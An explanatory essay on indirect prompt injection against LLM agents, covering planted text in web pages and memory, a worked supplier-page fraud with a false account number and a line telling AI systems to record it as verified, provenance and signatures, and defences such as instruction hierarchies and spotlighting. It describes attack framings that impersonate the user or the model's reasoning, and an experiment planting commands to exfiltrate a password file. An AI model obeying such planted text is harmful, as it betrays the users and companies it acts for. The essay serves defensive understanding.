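# Prompt injection through content a model reads, and why the origin of text does not make it safe

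## What prompt injection is and how planted text reaches a model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that continues text. The attacker adds a passage to the text the model works from, and the passage changes what the model does. In the earliest cases, attackers typed the passage into a chat box. Developers have since connected models to search engines, mailboxes and company files, so the passage can now be in a web page or email that the model opens while working for someone else. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party inserting misleading instructions into a conversation between a user and an AI. It compares this to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving up their passwords.

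The comparison with phishing is only partly accurate. Someone who opens a phishing email sees a sender and a subject line, and can keep the email separate from what their boss told them. A language model receives the boss's words, the email and its own earlier output as a single sequence of text.

### What the model receives

A language model takes in tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word in a fixed vocabulary. It computes a likely next token from the tokens so far, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, including both input and output.

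Users rarely see this sequence in full. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The input starts with general instructions and a list of available tools, followed by facts about the local environment, such as the working directory, and then the user's message. The model responds with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that specifies an action for the harness, such as running a command or looking something up. The harness, not the model, carries out the call. It then appends the result to the existing text and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

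A language model that can call tools in a loop like this is an agent. Bolin says an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A page the harness fetched at the third call is still in the input at the fortieth, a little below the user's request, unless the harness has shortened the history to save room.

The harness gives each part a role tag, which marks whether the text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. OpenAI has published the format it used to train its gpt-oss models. Its five roles are system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. Each message begins with a special token and the name of the role. A second special token marks the start of the content, and a third ends the message. In OpenAI's worked example, the system text, the developer's instructions, the user's question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's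 reasoning, its tool call and the returned weather data form one unbroken string. When messages conflict, the model should rank them in the order of the five roles, with tool results last.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, write that the tool tag should mark text as outside content, which a model may use but should never obey. They also point out that everything reaches the model as "a single continuous stream of tokens". The tags are part of that stream, so a model has to learn to respect them in training, and so far training has taught this unreliably.

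### Direct and indirect injection

The company Preamble seems to have been the first to identify prompt injection. It privately reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" might work on services built on GPT-3. Willison (2025), the software developer whose posts popularized the term, traces it to that tweet.

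Those posts began in September 2022. Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an order to drop the translation and output something else. GPT-3 followed the order, even when Goodside's prompt warned at some length that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, saw this as a security hole because companies were already building products by adding their customers' text to a prewritten prompt. Three days after he wrote, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to say that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

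All of these are direct prompt injections, in which the attacker types text that overrides the developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that people had assumed the attacker was the user. Once an application retrieves content by itself, an outsider can steer it without using it directly. Indirect prompt injection is steering a model through planted text in content it reads. Planted text is any text an attacker has put where a model will read it, whether it is an instruction or a false statement.

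Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on mock applications of their own. Bing Chat could read the page the user had open in the browser, so they put instructions in a part of the page's source that browsers do not display. In one test, Bing Chat persuaded the user to give their real name. In another, it told the user about a free gift card and urged them to click quickly. A mock email program read an incoming message containing the attack and forwarded it to the people in the address book. In an application with a simple memory, the model stored part of the attack there and behaved normally after a reset, but came back under the attacker's control when the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory.

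The researchers ran the mock applications on prepared content and tested Bing Chat on their own pages, so their work showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed. Attackers have since tried it on the live web.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get past the model's own safety training. By Willison's definition, preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection occurs only when somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text. Usage has not settled, though. The US standards agency NIST filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison calls a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if the user's message imitates a more privileged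 role.

Indirect injection is easier to distinguish from jailbreaking, since the user has asked for nothing improper and is usually the victim. But jailbreaking techniques can also work in indirect injection. Bing Chat would end the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but Greshake and colleagues found that the same sort of text worked when it arrived in retrieved content.

Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants text in the material a developer will use to train a model. This alters the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for everyone who uses the finished model. Indirect injection leaves the weights unchanged, and a page published this morning can work against a model whose training ended last year. Greshake and colleagues compare their attack with earlier work on hidden backdoors in language models and note that indirect injection takes less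 skill and money and almost no control over the model.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases that it resembles. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up its customers by username, and a carelessly written program builds each command by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks. The database's parser, which separates commands from values by fixed rules, treats the quotation marks as the edges of the value. A visitor who types a quotation mark therefore ends the value early, and the parser reads the rest of the entry as a command. In Willison's example, that command deletes the table of users.

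A parameterised query prevents this attack. The program writes the command with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately, so what the visitor types can't change the command's structure. The database treats a quotation mark in the username as an ordinary character, and only searches for a customer whose name matches the text the visitor typed.

Willison at first hoped that language models could also take instructions in one parameter and data in another. Niel Thiart pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injections in the input field still worked on it. Goodside suggested wrapping the data in quotation marks, much as careful database programmers do, but Brian Mastenbrook found a way around that. Four days after the post that named prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt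 injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts were "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

The Codex harness shows where the analogy fails. It keeps the user's request and the tool results in separate, labelled fields, much like a parameterised query. But a server then turns those fields into a single sequence of tokens, and there is no command parser to process it. The same network, with the same weights, processes both the request and the fetched page, and whether a sentence acts as an order depends on what the network computes from it. A careful harness can prevent outsiders from forging the special tokens that mark the edges of a message, but it can't prevent the text between them from acting as an order.

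*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, says that many security professionals with a background in web applications misunderstand prompt injection because the analogy with SQL injection comes so readily. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

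David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what it can do once confused.

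This is an expert's hedged judgement about how current models work, and nobody has proved it. It also applies only to the model. The harness is ordinary software with real parsers, and it can still block a payment.

### What the attacker controls

In an indirect injection, the attacker controls some of the content the model will read, but not the model, the system prompt or the user's words. The attacker usually cannot see the conversation either, so they have to write the text in advance and guess what the user will ask for.

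An attacker can plant text in many places. Greshake and colleagues list websites and social media posts, which an attacker can push up the search rankings, as well as shared code and its documentation. An attacker can also email the text instead of waiting for a model to find it, or get users to copy a snippet from a web page and paste it into the chat. The attacker may hide the text in an image, or use a short passage that directs the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

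An injection can work even when the attacker can't see the conversation. In the test where Bing Chat tried to get the user's name, the planted instructions only gave it the goal and told it to be discreet, and the model generated the small talk and flattery itself. Injections against GitHub Copilot, which completes code for programmers, lost much of their effect inside larger programs. David C expects that attackers will often need several attempts, and therefore recommends that operators log failed tool calls.

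### The supplier's page

A company buys its packaging from a supplier and uses an AI assistant for office work. The assistant is an agent that can open web pages, save notes and make payments. A stranger has changed one page of the supplier's website, perhaps with a stolen password. Nearly everything on the page is still genuine, including the delivery times and the minimum order. But the stranger has replaced the supplier's bank account number with a false one and added a line telling AI systems to record the account as verified.

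An employee asks the assistant to look up the supplier's terms and payment details and keep them for later. The harness sends the request to the model, the model calls a tool to fetch the page, and the harness appends the page under a tool tag. The model then saves a note in its own words with the supplier's name, the thirty-day payment term and the account number.

The line addressed to AI systems is an order, and it succeeds only if the model does something the employee never asked for, which could be detected. A supplier has little reason to address its customers' software, so a model might be trained to ignore such lines, or a filter might remove them.

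The false account number contains no instruction. It looks like any other supplier's account number, and the attack succeeds when the model finds the payment details and writes them down, as the employee wanted. A model that ignored every instruction on the page would still copy it. Parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, would not help either, because a database that uses them can still store a false account number. OpenAI and David C both define prompt injection in terms of instructions, so the number might not count as an injection under their definitions, even though the stranger would still get paid.

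Weeks later, a colleague starts a new session and asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The harness loads the note. In the memory experiment by Greshake and colleagues, the stored text included part of the attack itself, with its instructions, so someone searching the memory for commands could have found it. This note need not contain any commands. The context window no longer contains the supplier's page or the line addressed to AI systems. The model has an invoice, a request from a legitimate user and a short note in the assistant's own words, and it fills in the account number from the note.

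## What the origin of a text can and cannot establish

Suppose the colleague who is about to pay the invoice asks where the account number came from. The assistant has kept good records, so it can correctly answer that the number came from the supplier's own website. Most people would find that reassuring and make the payment, even though the account belongs to a stranger.

"Where does this come from?" can mean at least four things: which channel the text came through, who wrote it, whether anybody altered it on the way, and what influenced the author, who may have copied it from somewhere else. The channel is the route by which the text reached the system, such as the user's keyboard, a fetched page or a tool that the harness logs in to. A text's provenance is a record of its channel, its author or both. Its lineage is the full record of the earlier texts that could have influenced it, which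 is much harder to keep.

Before acting on a text, someone also needs to know whether it is true, whether following it will do harm, and whether its author is entitled to give orders here. For the supplier's page, the three answers differ considerably.

| Question | Answer for the supplier's page |
|---|---|
| Channel | It came straight from the supplier's real web address. |
| Authorship | The supplier wrote nearly all of it. A stranger wrote the account number and the line addressed to AI systems. |
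| Authenticity | Nobody altered the page on its way to the assistant. The stranger had altered it before the server sent it. |
| Influence | The page gives no sign of what its authors had read. |
| Truth | The delivery times are right and the account number is false. |
| Harm | Showing the page to the employee does no damage. Paying the account does. |
| Authority | Neither the supplier nor the stranger may give orders to the company's assistant. |

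Even the genuine supplier has no authority over the assistant. It can state its payment terms, and the company can accept them, but a sentence on the supplier's website telling customers' software to pay early would not bind the assistant.

### Cases where the answers differ

When a stranger comments on a reputable newspaper's website, the browser can confirm that the page came from the newspaper, but the newspaper did not write the comment. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) defines content as untrusted "if the page owner cannot vouch for it, regardless of its origin". This definition covers reviews, comments and material the owner pulled in from elsewhere, such as another company's listings.

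The same problem arises with authenticated tools inside a company. Suppose the harness logs in to the company's helpdesk with a valid password and retrieves a customer's ticket. The login shows that the assistant is allowed to use the helpdesk, but it doesn't show that the ticket is safe, because anyone with an email address could have written it.

In another case, the supplier's accountant takes a call from someone posing as the bank, believes that the company's account has moved, and updates the website herself. The new account number is false, even though the channel is genuine, the accountant is honest and authorized to edit the page, and nobody has altered her text. Only the lineage would reveal the problem, but a phone call leaves no text to record.

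Text from an unknown source can also be accurate. For example, an anonymous user on a trade forum might post a supplier's correct account number. A reader can't establish who wrote the post or why, but a payment to that account would reach the supplier.

### The argument, premise by premise

These cases support a short argument:

1. A provenance record identifies a channel or an author.
2. Whether a text is safe to rely on depends on its content and on what the reader does with it.
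3. The same channel, or the same author, can supply both safe and unsafe text.
4. Provenance alone therefore does not imply safety.

The origin of a text does not establish that it is safe, because two texts with the same origin can differ in safety even when used for the same purpose. If a stranger breaks into a supplier's website and changes the bank details on a page, both versions of the page have the same recorded channel, but a payment based on the new version goes to the stranger instead of the supplier.

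A more detailed record, such as a website log of each sentence's author, might distinguish the stranger's edits from the supplier's, unless the stranger had used an employee's password. It would not help with the deceived accountant, because the log would show the same author for last year's correct number and today's false one.

The second premise is needed because the same sentence can be safe for one use and dangerous for another. An assistant that reports "the website gives this account number" is telling the truth, but if it sends a payment to that account, the company loses money.

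Someone could reject the third premise for a channel that is closed tightly enough. They could also accept the whole argument but reply that it proves very little, since evidence can support a conclusion without implying it.

### Reputation as evidence

People often rely on reputable sources, and they are usually right to. RAND's *Data Provenance* recommends trust filters and content scoring for language models that retrieve documents, so that the models work only from vetted material. It suggests scoring sources by signals such as citation counts and institutional affiliation.

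A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a signal can be worth. Suppose that 2% of the supplier account numbers an assistant finds online are false. Of the correct numbers, 90% are on the supplier's own website. Fraudsters mostly use lookalike sites and forum posts, so only 10% of the false numbers are there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a number from the supplier's own website is false is

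(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0023,

or about one in 440. Knowing the origin has cut the risk to roughly a ninth of what it was.

That figure depends on where fraudsters put their false numbers, which they can change. Once they learn that assistants trust suppliers' own websites, they have a reason to break into those sites. If 90% of false numbers are on suppliers' websites, the same share as for correct numbers, the probability returns to 2% and the origin provides no information. At 99%, the probability rises to about 2.2%, and the reputable origin becomes weak evidence against the number.

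The risk is lower when it is harder for an attacker to add text to a source. An attacker needs to do some work to steal a supplier's password but almost none to post a review. A source's reputation is therefore only about as reliable as its owner's ability to keep strangers out, and a score based on past behaviour will be too generous once attackers respond to it.

Even the favourable figure may not be good enough for a payment. On an invoice for 40,000 euros, a 0.23% chance that the account is false means an expected loss of about 90 euros. Phoning the supplier on a number the company already had costs less than that, though nobody would bother to call to check an answer about delivery times.

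### Channels that admit no outsiders

Now suppose the account number comes from the company's own payment ledger, which only three clerks can edit. The entry may be safe, but the restriction on editing establishes only that no stranger typed it. To conclude that the number is correct, one must also assume that each clerk is honest and careful and that their sources were right. If a stranger put the number on the supplier's website and a clerk copies it from there, the stranger's text enters the ledger under the clerk's name.

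Text the user enters can also contain injected instructions, because users paste things other people wrote. The assistant's own notes can contain them too, because even though only the model writes the notes, it bases them on what it has read.

Nikolić and colleagues' defence for agents that browse the web relies on an explicit assumption that a site's owner puts no adversarial content in the parts of the page they control. They argue that any guarantee must start by trusting something, and that this assumption is modest. They report that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, most of them run by established organizations with strong reasons to protect their content.

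This is a fair argument about whether owners are malicious. It is less useful for the supplier, which is honest and wants customers to have the right number, but has lost control of a password. The stranger's text is in the part of the page that belongs to the owner. Nikolić and colleagues also leave out software flaws that would let an attacker rewrite a page, because they consider preventing them the site's responsibility.

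### What signatures and content credentials attest

Cryptography can make a record of origin much harder to forge. To sign a text digitally, the signer computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and combines the hash with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a digital signature provides assurance that "the claimed signatory signed the information" and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature to prove to a third party who signed. That proof could matter a great deal in court after a fraud, but it does not establish that an account number in the signed text is correct.

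A valid signature on an email establishes little about who wrote the text. In DKIM, a mail server signs outgoing messages on behalf of a domain. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) separates the identity of the signer from that of the purported author, and allows relays and mailing lists to sign as well. If a salesperson at a supplier forwards a message containing a paragraph by an attacker, the supplier's server signs the whole email, including that paragraph, and the signature passes every check.

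Hansen, Crocker and Hallam-Baker (2009) write in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Service Overview* that a valid signature "neither lowers nor raises the level of trust associated with the message". A message that was untrustworthy when sent is equally untrustworthy on arrival. DKIM supplies a reliable name, and other services then judge whoever is behind that name. Hansen et al. describe a whitelist that lets authenticated mail from reputable senders skip some anti-abuse filters. Such a whitelist makes an account with one of those senders more useful to an attacker.

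Content credentials, defined by a standards body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are signed records of a file's history. A camera or piece of software collects statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions, such as what device made it or what edits were applied. It ties these to the file with a hash, so that later changes can be detected, and signs the bundle. Trust in the record is based on the signer's identity.

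In a white paper, C2PA (2025) writes that credentials make no "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". A checker establishes that the data is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, that it belongs to this file, and that the signer is associated with a known trust list. C2PA's terms "Valid" and "Trusted" can mislead because neither describes the content. In C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "Valid" means that the credential and the content are intact, and "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, a 2026 preprint, also states that a valid C2PA signature does not certify that the assertions are true.

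Credentials can also record some of a file's history. C2PA lets a signer list the file's "ingredients", such as the image it started from or the prompt given to an image generator. But this list is another set of statements by the signer, and C2PA acknowledges that the history may have gaps.

In September 2025, Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he encoded the picture in Nikon's own file format and exploited a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. The signature came from a Nikon camera, and the picture passed validation. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then invalidated every certificate it had issued for its image authenticity service.

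Revocation only works if the software that checks a credential also checks whether it has been revoked. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis of recent versions of the C2PA standard, reports that C2PA does not require conforming software to do this, and concludes that C2PA meets none of its claimed security goals. Even if C2PA fixed flaws like these, a photographer could still use a perfectly secure camera to photograph a staged scene.

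### The confused deputy

In the invoice example, the bank receives a payment request from the company's assistant with genuine credentials, so any check on who sent it will succeed. The security term for this situation is "confused deputy", which David C applied to language models. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

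Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

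The operating system had identified the requester correctly. Hardy explains that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have been enough, because other files in the directory were also sensitive, and some people had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

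Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give for it, and knowing the file's name would not be enough to make the compiler write there.

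An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it reads one party's text and acts with another party's permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the attack as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The problem is worse in chains of agents. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes agents that accept instructions or summaries from other agents without verifying their authority, which lets a compromised agent with few permissions get a more powerful one to act for it.

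Capabilities would help with the invoice. The company could give the assistant a separate permission for each approved payee instead of a general power to pay any account. The assistant could not then pay an account just because its number appeared in the note. Somebody would still have to find the supplier's real account number when setting up the payee, and if they took it from the website, the capability would let the assistant pay the stranger.

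### Why bad origins settle more than good ones

A reader can safely act on a text only if the facts it relies on are right, the action is harmless, and any order in it comes from someone entitled to give it. A text's origin can sometimes show that one of these conditions fails, which is reason enough to refuse. An order in a fetched web page comes from somebody with no authority over the assistant, so the harness can reject the order without judging whether it is sensible. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a model built on this principle. The application labels each piece of input by its origin, and the model is designed to let external text inform the answer without acting as an instruction.

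A bad origin can justify refusing a text, but relying on a text takes more than a good origin, which may establish that the author was entitled to speak without establishing that the author was right. The design in *Origin Is All You Need* could block the line addressed to AI systems and still let the false account number through.

Refusing a text does not show that it is false. The anonymous forum post, for example, had the right account number. An assistant that ignored everything of uncertain origin would miss a lot of correct information and be of little use for research. C2PA advises caution when credentials are missing or invalid, but notes that a file may lack them because its maker's tool doesn't support them or because some software stripped them out. Hansen and colleagues go further for email, saying that a recipient should treat a message with a broken signature exactly like an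 unsigned one and rely on the usual filters.

How much caution makes sense depends on how much trouble refusing would cause. For the invoice, refusing means a phone call and perhaps a day's delay, so the colleague has good reason not to send money to an account number of unknown origin. The colleague should make the same phone call when the number came from the supplier's own website.

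## Why a model follows text whatever its label says

When the harness fetches the supplier's page, it puts the whole page under a tool tag, including the instruction for AI systems to record the account as verified. The tag correctly shows the model where the instruction came from. Models have still followed instructions like this, and researchers now have some evidence about why.

### Training a model to rank its sources

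Because role tags are only more tokens, a model has to learn to respect them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) aimed to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize instructions by source, with the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, the model's own outputs, and finally tool results. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because those models gave a stranger's web page as much power as the developer.

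A model that ignored everything except the system message would be useless. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to reply in Spanish, it should reply in Spanish. Wallace and colleagues therefore separated lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones from those that conflict with them or are unrelated. To teach the model to follow the first kind, they split requests such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For the second kind, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction.

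Wallace and colleagues treated web pages most strictly, assuming that a model should follow no instruction it finds on one. They trained an attacker model to insert instructions into search results that would divert the main model from its task. They then trained the main model to give the same answer it had given before the insertion.

The training improved resistance on all of Wallace and colleagues' main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved resistance by up to 34% to kinds of attack they had left out of the training data, such as instructions in the output of tools other than the browser. But the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. They thought the model was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and suggested that changing the network itself might help.

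Developers now use the same idea in a more elaborate form. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank four sources: system, developer, user and tool. They also give the ranking an exact definition. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions of the i-th source allow, counting down from the system. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

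Each source can narrow the set of acceptable responses, but an instruction that would leave no acceptable response has no effect. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user demands it, no response satisfies both, so the user's demand has no effect.

A model that applied this rule literally would follow the stranger's line. The employee asked for a note of the supplier's payment details, and a note that also calls the account "verified" is compatible with that request. The model would ignore the line only if a higher-ranking source had told it to take no instructions from web pages, or if it had been trained to treat all such instructions as conflicts, as Wallace and colleagues' model was.

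To train GPT-5-Mini on their ranking, Guo and colleagues wrote tasks simple enough for a short program to grade. For each task, an attacking model wrote a conflicting lower-ranking message, tried it on the model in training and revised it based on the result. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the share of attacks resisted in a fixed set of injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%. But human testers who could keep revising their attempts still broke 11.7% of the tasks they tried, down from 36.2% before training.

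Some of this ranking also develops without special effort. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), training data now consists largely of conversations with role tags, in which the model nearly always follows the system message. A model trained on them learns to give more weight to system and user text and less to tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a finer ranking with five levels and accounts for the severity of a violation in training. Extra levels help only if the model can tell which level a passage belongs to.

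### Measuring which role a text registers as

A model that obeys a command in a web page may have identified the command as tool output and obeyed it anyway, or misidentified it as something the user said. The response looks the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues looked at what happens inside the network before the model responds.

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible answer and converts the sums into probabilities. Ye and colleagues trained probes to determine from a token's hidden state which role tag the token was in.

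The researchers could not train the probe on ordinary conversations, because text in user tags also tends to sound like a user, with questions and requests, and text in assistant tags tends to sound like an assistant. The probe could then score well by detecting questions, without picking up any effect of the tags.

So Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put a copy of each passage in each role's tags: system, user, the model's private reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the same words appeared under every tag, the probe could learn only from how the tag changed the hidden states of the text inside it. They left out the hidden states of the tags themselves and added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role. They call the probe's probability that a token belongs to the user that token's "Userness".

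Because of this design, the probe could not learn what users sound like. If it still gives a high user score to text that only sounds like a user, the model's hidden states must represent sounding like a user in much the same way as they represent the user tag.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an openly released OpenAI model. The assistant's replies scored 96% for the assistant role with the correct tags and 92% with all the tags removed. When the researchers put the entire conversation in user tags, the replies still scored 92% for assistant and only 1% for user.

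To get closer to an actual injection, they took user messages from 200 real conversations and put them first in user tags and then in tool tags, as if the harness had fetched them from a web page. If the tags determined how the models represented the text, the user score should have dropped to about zero in tool tags.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
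|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag raised the messages' tool score somewhat in all four models, from about 5% or less when the same messages were in user tags. But the wording had a much larger effect than the tag. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

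A text's position, like its wording, can outweigh its tag. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the beginning of the sequence scored high for the system role even without a tag, and the score fell as the text went on. When Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in, it scored only about 5%. System prompts normally come first, so the model seems to have learned to treat position as a sign of the role.

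To find out whether role confusion matters for attacks, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts against an agent built on gpt-oss-20b. The agent was asked to summarize a web page, and its workspace contained a file of simulated passwords. Each page was a Wikipedia article with a planted command to send the file to an outside address. The command was always the same, but they surrounded it with one of 212 short framings. Some claimed in plain words that the user had written the command, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some did not indicate a role.

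When the attempts were sorted by the user score of the command alone, 2% succeeded in the lowest band and 70% in the highest. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all attempts but all of the top 5% by user score. A false statement about who wrote the text therefore had some of the same effect inside the model as a real tag.

To test whether the user score mattered or these framings were simply better attacks, Ye and colleagues used a logistic regression, which models how the odds of success depend on several factors at once. The user score still predicted success after they accounted for the role each framing claimed. Its coefficient was 6.01, so a rise of ten percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about e^0.601, or 1.8.

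This is good evidence that the score captures something relevant, though it comes from one model, one command and ten articles. A framing could also make a command more effective in a way the regression leaves out. Role confusion made an attack more likely to work, but three in ten attempts failed even in the highest band. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked six models. Planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning got past the defences of all six far more often than standard attacks did.

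The probe results cover four open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Linear probes also detect only information that a weighted sum can pick out, so they could miss the true tag if a model stores it in some other form. Ye and colleagues reply that the scores predict which attacks work, and that tags, wording and explicit claims about the author all move the same score. That shows the score is meaningful, but it does not rule out a second, better record of the tag elsewhere in the network. If there is one, the models did not use it enough to stop the attacks.

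### Perceiving a role and remembering an attack

Most models resist many planted commands, and Ye and colleagues propose two possible reasons. A model may correctly represent the text as tool output and ignore any command in it, however the attacker words it. Or it may have memorized the attack. For example, it may refuse a request to send out a password file because many similar requests appeared in its training data.

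A model that perceives roles and a model that relies on memory of known attacks can get the same score on a test of familiar attacks. But the first should handle a new attack as well as an old one, while the second might not recognize it. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely on memory. Their evidence includes their own probes and earlier work in which people who adapted their attacks to the model succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

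Memorization also causes problems for the user. A model that resists theft by being suspicious of every request to upload a file will also be suspicious of its own user's requests. It has to decide whether the request seems acceptable, when it should only have to check who made it. Ye and colleagues object that this moves control from the person in charge to the model's judgement.

They may be too quick to treat these as the only two possibilities. An assistant asked to look up payment terms could ignore a command to send out a password file because the command has nothing to do with payment terms. It wouldn't need to identify who wrote the command or remember similar attacks. This would also work against new attacks that ask for something unrelated to the task. It would help much less against the stranger's line, which asks the assistant to add a word to a note it is already writing.

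The results of Guo and colleagues also suggest that the training teaches a model more than a list of known attacks, since the improvement carried over to attacks and tasks outside the training data. But their human testers still found attacks that worked. A model can learn patterns that cover many new attacks without learning to reliably represent where a text came from, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for the cases those patterns miss.

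### Making the source visible in the text

One response is to mark untrusted text conspicuously. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, they used the system prompt to explain the mark and tell the model not to obey the marked text.

The simplest way to distinguish a document from the user's request is to put delimiters, such as angle brackets, around it. In datamarking, the harness replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole text. In encoding, the harness converts the document into a string of letters, digits and symbols, using a code such as base64. Capable models can read base64, and the encoded document is easy to tell apart from the user's request.

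Hines and colleagues tested these defences on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in more than half of the documents when asked to summarise them. Delimiters cut that rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was much worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text first, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

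They did not recommend delimiters. An attacker who finds out which delimiters a developer uses can include them in the planted text to make part of it appear to be outside the document. Datamarking is harder to escape, because the harness can strip the chosen character from the document before adding its own. Still, the attacks in these tests were variations on one simple pattern, and the models date from 2023.

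Google later tested a version of spotlighting on Gemini that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by splitting the phrases that trigger an injection into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to react to them. Hines and colleagues had instead described their marks as a signal of provenance. Splitting up trigger phrases may still be useful, but it gives little reason to expect protection against an attack that doesn't depend on one. Google also expected the defence to do poorly against attacks in some languages.

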